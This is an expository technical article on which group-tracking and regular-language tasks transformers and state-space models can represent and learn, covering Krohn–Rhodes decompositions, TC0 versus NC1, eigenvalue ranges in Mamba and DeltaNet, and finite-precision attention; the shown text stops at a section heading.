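The depth bound for A5 depends on a question that was still open in August 2026, when the author of an online catalogue of open problems last verified its entry *TC0 wires*. *TC0 wires* describes how close existing methods come to answering the question. These methods count a circuit's wires, the connections between its gates. A threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits, where c is about 2.41. At depth 4 the exponent is only about 1.03, while the number of wires in a TC0 circuit can grow as any polynomial in n.

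Even so, a modest-looking improvement would be enough to separate TC0 from NC1. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that the two classes differ if a bound of the same form holds for every c above 1, for some problem that is as hard as anything in NC1, such as the word problem for A5. Progress on more restricted circuits has also been slow. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, improved a record that had stood for about a decade for circuits with two layers of threshold gates.

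One reason for the slow progress is the *natural proofs* barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s. Many proofs that a problem is hard for some class of circuits rely on a property that most functions have but functions computable by those circuits lack. Such a property would also distinguish truly random functions from pseudorandom ones that the circuits can compute. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions in TC0 that seem to be pseudorandom. If they are, a proof that a problem is hard for TC0 cannot rely on such a property.

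AI settled many old questions in complexity theory that autumn, so a status from August needed checking again by December. *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports on an OpenAI release in October that covered 372 open problems. One result shows that randomness adds no power to algorithms with logarithmic memory. It does not settle whether TC0 equals NC1, because both classes lie inside the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic problem takes exponential time (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

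The most relevant result came in November, when Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Proving that TC0 and NC1 differ would also require a lower bound, but this one applies to circuits that add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary Boolean circuits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) concludes that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

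None of these results settles whether TC0 equals NC1, which appears to be still open in early December 2026. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, and that is reasonable evidence that they do, though the failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that widely used hardness assumptions can be false. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the limit on non-solvable automata would disappear, and transformers of constant depth and polynomial width could simulate A5 as well.

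## Which automata can state-space models track?

A state-space model can run in parallel, by an associative scan, because its update is linear in the state h:

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t).

If the input could choose any matrix for A, one layer could run any automaton. The state would be a vector with a 1 at the automaton's current state and 0 everywhere else, and each input would be a matrix that moves the 1 to the next state. The problem is the cost. To combine two steps of the scan, the computer has to multiply two d × d matrices, which takes about d³ multiplications by the usual method. Most designers therefore make A diagonal, which brings the cost down to about d. A diagonal layer is a row of d separate machines that each hold a single number and update it by

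h → λh + b,

where the input chooses λ and b. The parts of a Krohn–Rhodes cascade that such a layer can run depend mainly on the values λ is allowed to take.

### Positive multipliers

Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps every multiplier λ between 0 and 1. This range is enough to track a flip-flop, because setting λ to 0 and b to a new value overwrites the memory, and setting λ to 1 and b to 0 leaves it unchanged.

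*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proves that if the network stores numbers with a fixed number of fractional bits, diagonal layers with no negative multipliers can recognise a regular language exactly when it is star-free. The proof that they can recognise every star-free language uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. The automaton of a star-free language is aperiodic, so it decomposes into a cascade of flip-flops, which stacked layers can run.

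The other half shows that these layers can't compute parity. Suppose the input consists only of toggles, so every step applies the same λ and b. If λ is below 1, h moves closer to b/(1 − λ) at each step, until the stored number stops changing. If λ is 1, h either stays where it is or grows by the same amount each time, and if λ is above 1, h usually grows faster and faster. h doesn't alternate in any of these cases. A growing h contains the full count, but the network would have to find the remainder of an ever larger number after normalisation has rescaled it. Sarrof and colleagues show that the layer's output converges, so it can't keep switching between "odd" and "even".

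They tested these predictions by training Mamba on 27 formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols. Eighteen of the languages were regular, and 11 of those were star-free. Mamba learned all 11 and stayed accurate on strings of 51 to 100 symbols, but it did poorly on the other seven regular languages, which require counting modulo a number. An LSTM, an older recurrent network with a nonlinear update, learned all 27. These results match the algebraic prediction of which regular languages Mamba would learn, at least at these lengths. The result depends on the number format, since *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* shows that a diagonal layer with nonnegative multipliers can count modulo any even number if it uses unsigned integers.

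### Negative and complex multipliers

Parity becomes easy if λ can be −1. A toggle multiplies the state h by −1, "do nothing" multiplies it by 1, and the sign of h gives the parity. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it scales some direction, so the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are the multipliers λ on its diagonal. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that computing parity at every length with finite precision requires at least one layer to have a negative or complex eigenvalue.

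Grazzi and colleagues replaced each of Mamba's multipliers s with 2s − 1, which extends the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without extra computation. They trained both versions on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. On parity, the best of three runs scored at chance with the original range and perfectly with the extended one.

Allowing negative multipliers still doesn't let a model count modulo 3. When the same input repeats, a real multiplier makes the state either converge or alternate between two values. Stacked layers can count modulo 4 or 8 by chaining parity counters. However, Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo any number that isn't a power of two requires complex eigenvalues.

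Multiplying a state by a complex number with absolute value 1 rotates it. Multiplying by e^(2πi/n) turns it by one nth of a circle, so n of these inputs bring it back to where it started. *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (Karuvally, Keller and colleagues, 2025) introduces AUSSM, a model in which every multiplier is a rotation chosen by the input. One layer can count modulo any n. However, a rotation never loses information, so AUSSM cannot run a flip-flop. Karuvally and colleagues therefore alternate AUSSM layers with Mamba layers, which supply the resets. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, the combination can recognise any regular language whose groups are all solvable, if the precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

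The rotation angle has to depend on the input. A fixed rotation turns by the same amount for "toggle" and "do nothing", so the total angle depends on the number of steps, not the number of toggles. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) reports results for Mamba-3, a 2026 version of Mamba with input-dependent rotations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 100 on parity and 95 on counting modulo 3. With fixed rotations, the scores were 4 and 1, about the same as with no rotations.

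### How many diagonal layers a group needs

Complex multipliers are the most general kind a diagonal layer can have, and Shakerinava and colleagues worked out exactly which groups layers with such multipliers can track. A layer tracks a group if, after reading each group element, it outputs the product of all the elements so far, for inputs of any length. They assume finite precision and allow the decoder, which turns states into outputs, to be any function.

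A single diagonal layer can track a group if and only if the group is commutative. For k layers, the condition is that the group G has a chain of subgroups

{e} = G₀ ⊲ G₁ ⊲ … ⊲ G_k = G,

where e is the identity, each subgroup is normal in the next, and each quotient G_{i+1}/G_i is commutative. Such a chain is a *subnormal series* of length k with commutative factors. The table applies the theorem to five groups. A4 is the group of even permutations of four objects, and C2 × C2 is two independent parity counters.

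| Group | Shortest series | Diagonal layers needed | Simple factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C60 | {e} ⊲ C60 | 1 | C2, C2, C3, C5 |
| S3 | {e} ⊲ C3 ⊲ S3 | 2 | C2, C3 |
| A4 | {e} ⊲ C2 × C2 ⊲ A4 | 2 | C2, C2, C3 |
| S4 | {e} ⊲ C2 × C2 ⊲ A4 ⊲ S4 | 3 | C2, C2, C2, C3 |
| A5 | none | no number is enough | A5 |

The number of simple factors can overestimate the required depth. C60 has four simple factors but needs only one layer, because a single coordinate can turn in steps of 1/60 of a circle. The depth depends on the number of commutative stages, so a complete Krohn–Rhodes decomposition is finer than the network requires. This number is the exact depth for diagonal state-space models, but only an upper bound for the transformer constructions for S3 and S4 in the previous section, which also used one attention layer per commutative stage.

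Without the vector b, one layer clearly couldn't track a non-commutative group, because diagonal matrices commute. With b, the order of updates can matter. For example, "set to 0" followed by "set to 1" leaves a different state from the reverse. Shakerinava and colleagues show that one layer still can't track non-commutative groups when b is included.

Suppose some input x shrinks a coordinate (|λ| < 1). In a finite group, repeating x some number of times gives the identity, so inserting any multiple of that number of copies after each original input doesn't change the correct answer. With enough copies, the coordinate reaches the same fixed value whatever it held before. The network still gives correct answers with that coordinate constant, so it doesn't need the coordinate. The same argument removes coordinates that grow or drift, since they end up stuck at the largest value the number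 format allows.

The remaining coordinates only rotate, and each must rotate about the same centre for every input. If two inputs rotated a coordinate about different centres, turning by some angle about one centre and back by the same angle about the other would shift the coordinate. Repeating this would push it out of range. Rotations about the same centre commute, so the group must be commutative. Conversely, every finite commutative group is a product of cyclic groups, each of which one rotating coordinate can track.

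For k layers, the proof removes one layer at a time. Let N be the set of elements of the group G that can share a first-layer state with the identity. The first layer can only rotate its state, so the inputs a, g, a⁻¹ rotate it by the same total amount as g alone. If g is in N, so is aga⁻¹, which makes N a normal subgroup. The products ab and ba also rotate the state equally, so the quotient G/N is commutative. The other k − 1 layers must track N by themselves, and the argument repeats until only the identity is left. The converse uses the cascade for groups from the first section, in which one layer tracks G/N and sends corrections to the layers above.

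The result that constant-depth transformers cannot track A5 depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. This theorem holds without that assumption, so no stack of finite-precision diagonal layers can track A5 at any depth.

### A two-layer network for S3

Shakerinava and colleagues also give explicit weights for a two-layer network that tracks S3. The network uses the fact that every permutation of three objects can be written as α swaps followed by β rotations, where α is 0 or 1 and β is 0, 1 or 2. For variables x, y and z, a "swap" exchanges the values of x and y, and a "rotation" moves each value one place to the right, with the last value going to the front. For example, swapping y and z is the same as one swap followed by two rotations.

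The first layer holds one complex number, which starts at 1 and turns by π for each swap, so it is always +1 or −1. The second layer turns by 2π/3 for each rotation, forwards if the first layer is now at +1 and backwards if it is at −1. Neither layer uses b. The table shows the network processing four inputs.

| Input | α, β | First layer | Turn in second layer | Angle of second layer | x, y, z |
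|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | +1 | – | 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| rotate | 0, 1 | +1 | +2π/3 | 2π/3 | 2, 0, 1 |
| swap x and y | 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | 2π/3 | 0, 2, 1 |
| rotate | 0, 1 | −1 | −2π/3 | 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| swap y and z | 1, 2 | +1 | +4π/3 | 4π/3 | 1, 2, 0 |

The swap between the two "rotate" inputs makes them turn the second layer in opposite directions, so they cancel. This is correct because rotating, swapping and rotating again has the same effect as a single swap. The sign and the angle have six possible combinations, one for each permutation in S3, so the decoder only has to look up the answer.

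The first layer stores the swap bit from the first section, and the second stores the counter modulo 3, whose updates depend on that bit. The network therefore directly implements the Krohn–Rhodes cascade for S3, with two complex numbers as its state.

### What training finds

The theorem shows that a suitable network exists. To test whether training produces one, Shakerinava and colleagues trained Mamba, Mamba with negative multipliers, AUSSM, a simplified AUSSM without b, and an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network. Each had one or two layers. The tasks were to track six commutative groups, the solvable groups S3 and A4, and the non-solvable group A5.

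The training sequences started at length 2 and grew to at most 60, and the test sequences went up to 1,000. For each kind of model, the experiment searched over three state sizes, three learning rates and three learning-rate schedules, with three random seeds, and reported the best seed. Each number in the table is the longest sequence length, of 100 or more, at which the model was more than 90% accurate. A cross means no such length was found. The one-layer result comes before the slash and the two-layer result after it.

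| Group | Negative Mamba | Simplified AUSSM | AUSSM | Nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 (parity) | 1000 / 1000 | 160 / 1000 | 1000 / 200 | 1000 / 1000 |
| C6 | × / × | 240 / 240 | 940 / 100 | 1000 / 1000 |
| C24 | × / × | 240 / 300 | 260 / 160 | 1000 / 1000 |
| C60 | × / × | 300 / 260 | 240 / × | × / × |
| C2 × C4 | × / 360 | 140 / 160 | 200 / × | 1000 / 1000 |
| C3 × C6 | × / × | 500 / 260 | 200 / 200 | × / × |
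| S3 | × / × | × / × | × / × | 1000 / 1000 |
| A4 | × / × | × / × | × / × | 1000 / 1000 |
| A5 | × / × | × / × | × / × | × / × |

Ordinary Mamba isn't in the table because it failed every task at both depths, as the theory predicts for positive multipliers.

Negative Mamba's results also match the theory in every case. One layer can track parity but not C2 × C4, which contains a counter modulo 4. Two layers can build that counter from two parity counters, and a trained two-layer model worked on sequences up to length 360. All the other groups contain an element that returns to the identity after three repetitions, so tracking them would require counting modulo 3, which a model with real multipliers can't do at any depth.

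Both versions of AUSSM tracked all six commutative groups with one layer. No two-layer state-space model tracked S3 or A4, although by the theorem two layers of complex multipliers are enough. Mamba failed on these two groups because neither version of it can represent a solution, whereas AUSSM can represent one but training didn't find it. The nonlinear network tracked both groups up to length 1,000, so the training data contained enough information to learn them.

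A second layer sometimes made AUSSM worse. On C6, its longest accurate length fell from 940 to 100, and it no longer passed on C60 or C2 × C4. Adding a layer doesn't reduce what the network can express, so the problem must lie in training. The lengths also vary in ways that the algebra can't explain. The simplified one-layer model reached 300 on C60 but only 160 on parity, which is a much smaller group. Each length is the best of three seeds at a 90% cutoff, so the exact numbers are weaker evidence than the consistent failure on S3 and A4.

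Shakerinava and colleagues then initialized AUSSM close to the hand-built S3 network. When the starting weights were close enough, the model learned the task and worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. Gradient descent can therefore converge to the cascade from nearby weights, but it doesn't reliably reach it from an ordinary random initialization. By contrast, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin found in 2024 that transformers' solutions to some tasks were isolated points in weight space.

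### Layers that mix coordinates

A layer can track a non-commutative group without a cascade if its matrices don't commute. DeltaNet is a recurrent layer that allows this while staying much cheaper than a layer with full matrices. Its matrix is

A = I − βkkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, and the input chooses the number β and the unit vector k. The matrix multiplies the part of the state that lies along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. At β = 1 it deletes that part, and at β = 2 it reverses it, which is a reflection.

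The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what this rules out. When the state has two coordinates and k = (1, −1)/√2, a layer with β = 2 swaps the two coordinates. With β = 1, it replaces both with their average and so loses the difference between them.

A reflection can therefore perform any swap of two objects. Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range of β and trained DeltaNet on S5, the permutations of five objects, using only swaps and the identity as inputs. Swaps can produce all 120 permutations, so the network still had to track a non-solvable group. A one-layer model with the wider range learned the task fully, while a five-layer model with the original range worked only slightly beyond the training length. When the inputs could be any permutation in S5, all the models failed before length 30.

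One reflection can swap two objects, but it can't perform every permutation. Moving five objects around in a cycle takes four swaps. In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) therefore apply several reflections for each input, so that A becomes a product of several matrices of the DeltaNet form. The computation grows in proportion to the number of reflections. They trained single layers on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of up to 512.

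S3 needed two reflections per input and S5 needed four, as expected from the number of swaps. By the same count, S4 should have needed three and A5 four, but two were enough for both because their elements can be represented as rotations in three dimensions, and any such rotation is a combination of two reflections. S4 is the group of rotations of a cube, which permute its four long diagonals, and A5 is the group of rotations of an icosahedron.

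Siems and colleagues checked whether a trained model used this geometry. In a model that had learned S4, they found one head where both values of β were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, so each step was a true reflection. Three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in that head's k vectors. These measurements cover a single head and don't include the effect of altering it, but they closely fit the rotations of a cube. The model seems to have learned S4 as a set of rotations in one layer, not as the three commutative stages of its decomposition.

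For this kind of layer, a group's simple factors are a poor predictor of how hard the group is to track. A5, which is simple and non-solvable, needs two reflections per input, and so does S4, which is solvable. The number of reflections depends on how compactly matrices can represent the group, which the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition doesn't describe.

The decomposition still matters for automata that also have resets. Grazzi and colleagues used it to prove that stacked layers of this type can recognise every regular language, with as many as 2^|Q| layers in the worst case. Permutation matrices implement the groups. For a reset, a zero matrix erases the old state and b supplies the new one. DeltaNet needs one factor for every dimension of the state to build a zero matrix. Gated DeltaNet, a later version, also multiplies the factor I − βkkᵀ by a number, and setting that number to 0 produces the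 zero matrix in one step. If β can reach 2, Gated DeltaNet can also perform a swap with a single factor.

A single layer whose matrices don't commute can track A5, though constant-depth transformers probably can't, because the layer's scan takes about log T rounds, in which it can multiply elements of A5. In a diagonal layer, the scan only multiplies and adds ordinary numbers, which constant-depth threshold circuits can also do. Diagonal state-space models therefore lie in TC0, as William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024.

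More expressive matrices don't remove the gap between what a network can do and what it learns. Siems and colleagues proved that two layers of DeltaNet, with one reflection per input, can track S3. In training, two layers did poorly, but three succeeded. Five layers weren't enough for S4. Adding reflections within a layer worked better than adding layers, which suggests that gradient descent is particularly ineffective at coordinating layers in a cascade.

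### Recurrences in large language models

Most recurrent layers used in large language models are of the less expressive kinds. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3* that large hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention, have adopted Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2 uses a single positive multiplier for the whole state, so its layers can reset but can't count modulo any number. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues, so their recurrent layers can't compute parity at every length either. Their attention layers may make up for some of this.

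Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and the Gated DeltaNet layers allow negative eigenvalues. In small-scale state-tracking tests, Merrill and colleagues found that both a purely recurrent model of this type and a hybrid remained almost perfectly accurate as the number of updates grew, while a transformer's accuracy fell quickly.

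The full model was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched the score of Olmo 3, a similar transformer, on a standard test of general knowledge with 49% fewer training tokens. The model replaces most of the attention layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from negative eigenvalues.

Changing only the eigenvalue range has had smaller and less consistent effects on language. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that the wider range improved predictions on code and mathematics but left overall prediction about the same or slightly worse. In *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026), allowing negative eigenvalues in models with 340 million parameters improved retrieval from the context. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) uses Gated DeltaNet with the wider range when converting a transformer trained on code into a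 partly recurrent model.

Complex multipliers have been slower to spread. Lahoti and colleagues tested Mamba-3 at up to 1.5 billion parameters, where its basic version averaged 0.6 percentage points higher than Gated DeltaNet across language tasks. That version also has a more accurate update rule, so its complex multipliers may not explain the whole difference.

Mamba-3's rotations still commute, so a single layer can't track S3. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) tries to remove this limit by adding matrices that mix coordinates. Its experiments are much smaller, with a Gated DeltaNet baseline of only about 334,000 parameters.

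## What changes when arithmetic has finite precision?

Liu and colleagues built a transformer that computes parity with a single attention layer. Their theorem seems to contradict one by Nowak and colleagues, who proved that a transformer with fixed precision and no position encodings can't recognise parity at every length, however many layers and heads it has.

The two theorems can both hold because the single-layer solution uses a different network for each input length T, with attention scores, width and precision that depend on T. Nowak and colleagues consider a single network, with fixed weights and a fixed number format, that has to handle strings of every length. A fixed number of bits can represent only finitely many totals, so such a network can't count indefinitely.

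How much the second theorem explains about real networks depends on when rounding starts to matter. The theorem seems more relevant because a trained model is a single fixed network, but models run only on strings of limited length, and a 32-bit counter fails only after nearly 17 million toggles.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but the next one it can represent is 2²⁴ + 2. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between them and rounds back to 2²⁴. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* gives the consequence for addition:

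(1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ = 0, but 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) = 1.

Rounded addition is therefore not associative, and a semigroup needs an associative operation. The semigroup description still works because its elements are functions on states, not numbers, and composing functions is always associative. Each input defines such a function on a finite set of states if the order of operations within each update is fixed and each update finishes before the next one begins.

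The second condition causes a problem for state-space models. An associative scan regroups the updates into blocks, so rounding can make its result differ from that of a step-by-step calculation. Strictly speaking, the algebra describes a state-space model when it processes one symbol at a time, as in text generation, but not when it runs a scan during training.

The number format also determines which groups a layer can contain. Sarrof and colleagues' result that diagonal layers with no negative multipliers can't compute parity still holds in floating point. In the update h → λh + b with λ ≥ 0, multiplying by λ, adding b and rounding all preserve order, so repeating an input can't make h alternate.

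Unsigned integers behave differently because they wrap around. In a 4-bit format, the number after 15 is 0. A layer can start at 15 and add 8 at every toggle, which gives 7, 15, 7, 15 and so on. The multiplier λ is always 1, so a layer with no negative multipliers computes parity exactly for sequences of any length.

This works for counting modulo 2, 4, 8 and other powers of 2, but not modulo 6. The paper's abstract states the result for every even modulus, as did the previous section, but the detailed theorem is narrower. With p bits, the reversible updates are those with an odd λ. There are 2^(2p−1) of them, so the size of any group they contain is a power of 2. This rules out counting modulo 3 and therefore modulo 6.

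Stacks of floating-point layers that allow λ = −1 recognise the same languages as stacks of unsigned-integer layers. But counting modulo 4 takes two of these floating-point layers and only one unsigned-integer layer.

A third kind of format clamps, replacing any result outside the range −c to c with the nearest end of the range. Clamping can make a linear formula nonlinear. Subtracting c, clamping, and adding c back turns every negative number into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged, as a ReLU does. A recurrent layer with full matrices and no activation function can use this to simulate any finite automaton.

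### What an attention head remembers

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier inputs, so its memory seems to grow with the string. But later positions can use that store only through the running numerator n and denominator d that a head has for each possible query q. An input with key k and value v changes them by

n → n + e^α(q,k) · v,  d → d + e^α(q,k),

where α(q, k) is the attention score. The head's output is n/d. Nowak and colleagues define the head's state as the full list of these pairs, with one pair for every query that could ever arise. If two strings lead to the same list, the head gives the same outputs on every continuation.

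The list is finite but enormous. If a query is a single 16-bit number, there are 65,536 possible queries. If n and d also have 16 bits each, the head has 2^2,097,152 possible states. This machine's semigroup is too large to write out, let alone decompose. But each input updates each query's (n, d) pair separately, so studying one pair is enough to prove which groups the head can contain.

The elements of a language's *syntactic semigroup* are classes of strings. Two strings are in the same class if swapping one for the other inside a longer string never changes whether that string belongs to the language. For parity, the syntactic semigroup is C2, the group of the parity counter. If a network recognises a language, the language's syntactic semigroup divides the network's semigroup, which lies inside the wreath product of the network's layers.

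A stack of layers cannot perform a task that needs a simple group none of the layers contains, by the converse that Krohn and Rhodes proved. For soft attention (the usual kind, with softmax weights), the argument is the same as for the diagonal layer. Adding a fixed amount and rounding preserves order, so when the same string of inputs repeats, every numerator and denominator only rises or only falls until it stops changing. No head therefore contains a nontrivial group, and the network can recognise only star-free languages.

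### Four kinds of attention

Nowak and colleagues used P. Stiffler's 1973 refinement of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to distinguish several kinds of attention. The flip-flop contains two smaller machines. One has the inputs "set to 0" and "set to 1" but no "do nothing". The other has "do nothing" and a single irreversible reset. Each kind of attention provides some of these parts.

| Attention | Parts it provides | Class | Can recognise | Can't recognise |
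|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of width one | two resets | definite | ends in ab | contains an a |
| Sharp soft attention | "do nothing" and one reset | R-trivial | some a comes before some b | two a's in a row |
| Window layers, then sharp layers | both of the above | locally R-trivial | two a's in a row | the latest write was 1 |
| Ordinary soft attention | full flip-flop | aperiodic | the latest write was 1 | an even number of a's |

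A head with a window of width one attends only to the previous position. Stacking such heads extends the range by a fixed amount, so the network can recognise only *definite* languages, where the last k symbols determine membership for some fixed k. In the semigroup of such a language, st = t whenever t is a product of enough elements, because recent inputs erase the effect of everything before them. Even a "do nothing" input pushes an older value out of the window, so these heads can't store a value indefinitely.

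Once an *R-trivial* automaton leaves a state, it never returns to it. Algebraically, no two different elements of its semigroup can each be turned into the other by multiplying on the right. An automaton can check that some a comes before some b with only two changes of state, one at the first a and one at the next b. Checking for two a's in a row breaks this rule, because a b after a single a sends the automaton back to its start state.

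A window solves this problem by detecting each "aa" as it passes, and a checklist can then record that one occurred. The combination is *locally R-trivial*, meaning that for every element e with ee = e, the elements of the form ese make up an R-trivial semigroup.

Sharp and ordinary soft attention differ only in how they treat very small weights. In a sharp head, an input has no effect if its weight is too small to change the denominator after rounding. Every change of state therefore raises some denominator, and denominators never fall, so the head can't return to an earlier state. In an ordinary head, such an input may still change the numerator, which is enough to make a rewritable memory.

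Suppose a head uses 32-bit arithmetic, its denominator is 2²⁶, every input has weight 1, and the numerator is −1, 0 or 1. Adding 1 no longer changes the denominator. An input with value 2²⁵ brings the numerator to exactly 2²⁵ after rounding, whatever it was before. An input with value −2²⁵ then brings it to 0, so the two inputs together erase the stored value. A further input with value 1 sets the numerator to 1, and inputs with value 0 leave it unchanged. The head now works as a flip-flop, because rounding lets those two inputs reset it.

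The construction is valid, but it needs values of about 33 million alongside values of 1, so a trained network seems unlikely to use it. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant bits, a value of 512 would be enough, although hardware often adds such numbers in 32 bits. Nowak and colleagues expect the choice of arithmetic to matter most for heavily quantised models, which store numbers with very few bits.

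All four classes are upper limits on what the network can recognise. Nowak and colleagues prove that networks can reach these limits under the assumption of *free wiring*, meaning that the maps that produce queries, keys and values, and the maps between layers, can be any functions between the finite sets involved. Real networks compute these maps with matrices and feedforward parts of limited size, so a particular architecture may not recognise everything in its class.

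The results also assume that each head adds from left to right. Adding from right to left would replace R-trivial with its mirror image, L-trivial. "The first letter is a" is R-trivial but not L-trivial, and the reverse is true of "the last letter is a." Software that splits long sums into blocks to run faster may follow neither order, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it.

### Earlier results for hard and soft attention

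Flip-flops are much easier to build with *hard attention*, in which each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies transformers in which each position attends only to earlier ones and there are no position encodings. One of its proofs uses the cascade of reset machines that the Krohn–Rhodes theorem gives for a star-free language. To simulate one of these machines, a head gives every reset the same high score and breaks ties in favour of the latest position. It then reads the state set by that reset.

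The tie-breaking rule provides the information about order that soft attention lacks. The ban on a head attending to its own position also matters, because without it, as in ordinary transformers, the network can't tell a symbol from several copies of it in a row. It then treats ab and aab alike, so it can't recognise the language of repeated ab's.

Yang and colleagues also proved that adding layers always increases what a network can compute. One example is deciding whether a string of a's, b's and c's contains k a's in a row, ignoring the c's. A hard-attention network that looks only backwards needs k layers. With precision that grows with T, three layers are enough for every k. The first counts the a's, the second looks up the count at the latest b, and the third checks whether the difference ever reached k. Limited precision can therefore increase the number of layers a task needs, even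 when the task remains possible.

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, found that soft attention with fixed precision and no position encodings recognises exactly the R-trivial languages, a smaller class than the one Nowak and colleagues give for ordinary soft attention. The two papers model the arithmetic differently. Li and Cotterell divide each weight by the total before adding up the values, and they ignore the order of addition. Nowak and colleagues divide after adding, so small contributions can still affect the numerator.

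Dividing first limits how many positions a head can attend to. If a head spreads its weight evenly over too many positions, each weight rounds to 0, and so does the output. The head might then miss something that occurred many times, but Li and Cotterell use a second head to prevent this. In the example below, a head can attend to only one position at a time, and the network has to detect whether a condition held at any earlier position.

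| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rows above are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head's output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head's output is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At position 4, the condition has already held twice, so the first head's weights vanish. The second head attends to earlier positions where the condition held and the first head had already found an example. Only a limited number of these positions can exist, so the second head's weights don't vanish. Combining the two heads gives the right answer at every position.

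Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and colleagues applied the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to rounding in a 2024 paper on chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. They treated adding a long list of numbers as an automaton whose state is the running total. Rounded addition preserves order, so this automaton is aperiodic and decomposes into flip-flops, which constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate. Polynomial-size circuits of this kind can't compute parity, so a transformer with constant depth and precision that answers without writing out intermediate steps can't compute it at all lengths either, even with position encodings.

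### What position encodings do to the algebra

The semigroup method requires the map from strings to their effects to be a *homomorphism*, meaning that the effect of a string is the effect of its first part followed by the effect of its second part. Position encodings violate this condition. Labelling the string ab with positions gives a₁b₂, and joining two labelled copies gives a₁b₂a₁b₂. But labelling abab gives a₁b₂a₃b₄, so the second ab can have a different effect from the first.

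The loss matters because position encodings can take a network beyond finite automata. Yang and colleagues give the example of an encoding that uses only two values to mark the middle of the string. With it, a network can check whether a string consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, with a # at each end and between the a's and b's, which no finite automaton can do for every length.

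Encodings that repeat are less disruptive. An encoding with period m acts as a counter modulo m at the start of the cascade that advances with every input symbol. Adding this counter restores the homomorphism. Yang and colleagues found that hard-attention transformers with periodic sine and cosine encodings recognise exactly the regular languages that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can recognise.

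A network of this kind can check whether a string has even length but not whether it has an even number of b's, because the group its encoding provides counts positions, not symbols. State-space models with fixed rotations have the same limitation.

### Trained transformers without position encodings

Li and Cotterell trained transformers of the kind in their theorem on 12 languages, five R-trivial and seven not. The training strings had up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had 41 to 500. They did 15 runs per language and counted a language as learned if at least one run reached 100% accuracy. The transformers learned all five R-trivial languages and none of the other seven. An LSTM reached 100% on all 12, so the training data contained enough information to learn them.

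The transformers scored at best 52.1% on parity and 64.8% on a language that depends only on the last letter. The second language is star-free, so by Nowak and colleagues' theorem an ordinary soft-attention network could recognise it. The trained networks instead matched the smaller class, as one would expect if networks don't learn the trick that uses very large values in training.

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three of the languages. On the two R-trivial languages, the networks made no errors, and a linear classifier could read the automaton's state from their internal vectors. On the third, the best network was 98.3% accurate, but the vectors for different states overlapped, and even a nonlinear classifier couldn't separate them perfectly. So high accuracy on individual symbols didn't mean the network had learned the automaton.

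The class in the theorem correctly predicted the result for all 12 languages, but rounding probably didn't cause the failures. With 32-bit numbers, a head can spread its attention over more than 10³⁷ positions before the weights round to zero, and the test strings had at most 500 symbols. The format can also distinguish every count up to 500, so a large enough network could store the parity of each one. But training on strings of up to 40 symbols doesn't reward a network for storing the correct parity of higher counts.

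## Does training find shallow solutions, and does algebra predict the depth?

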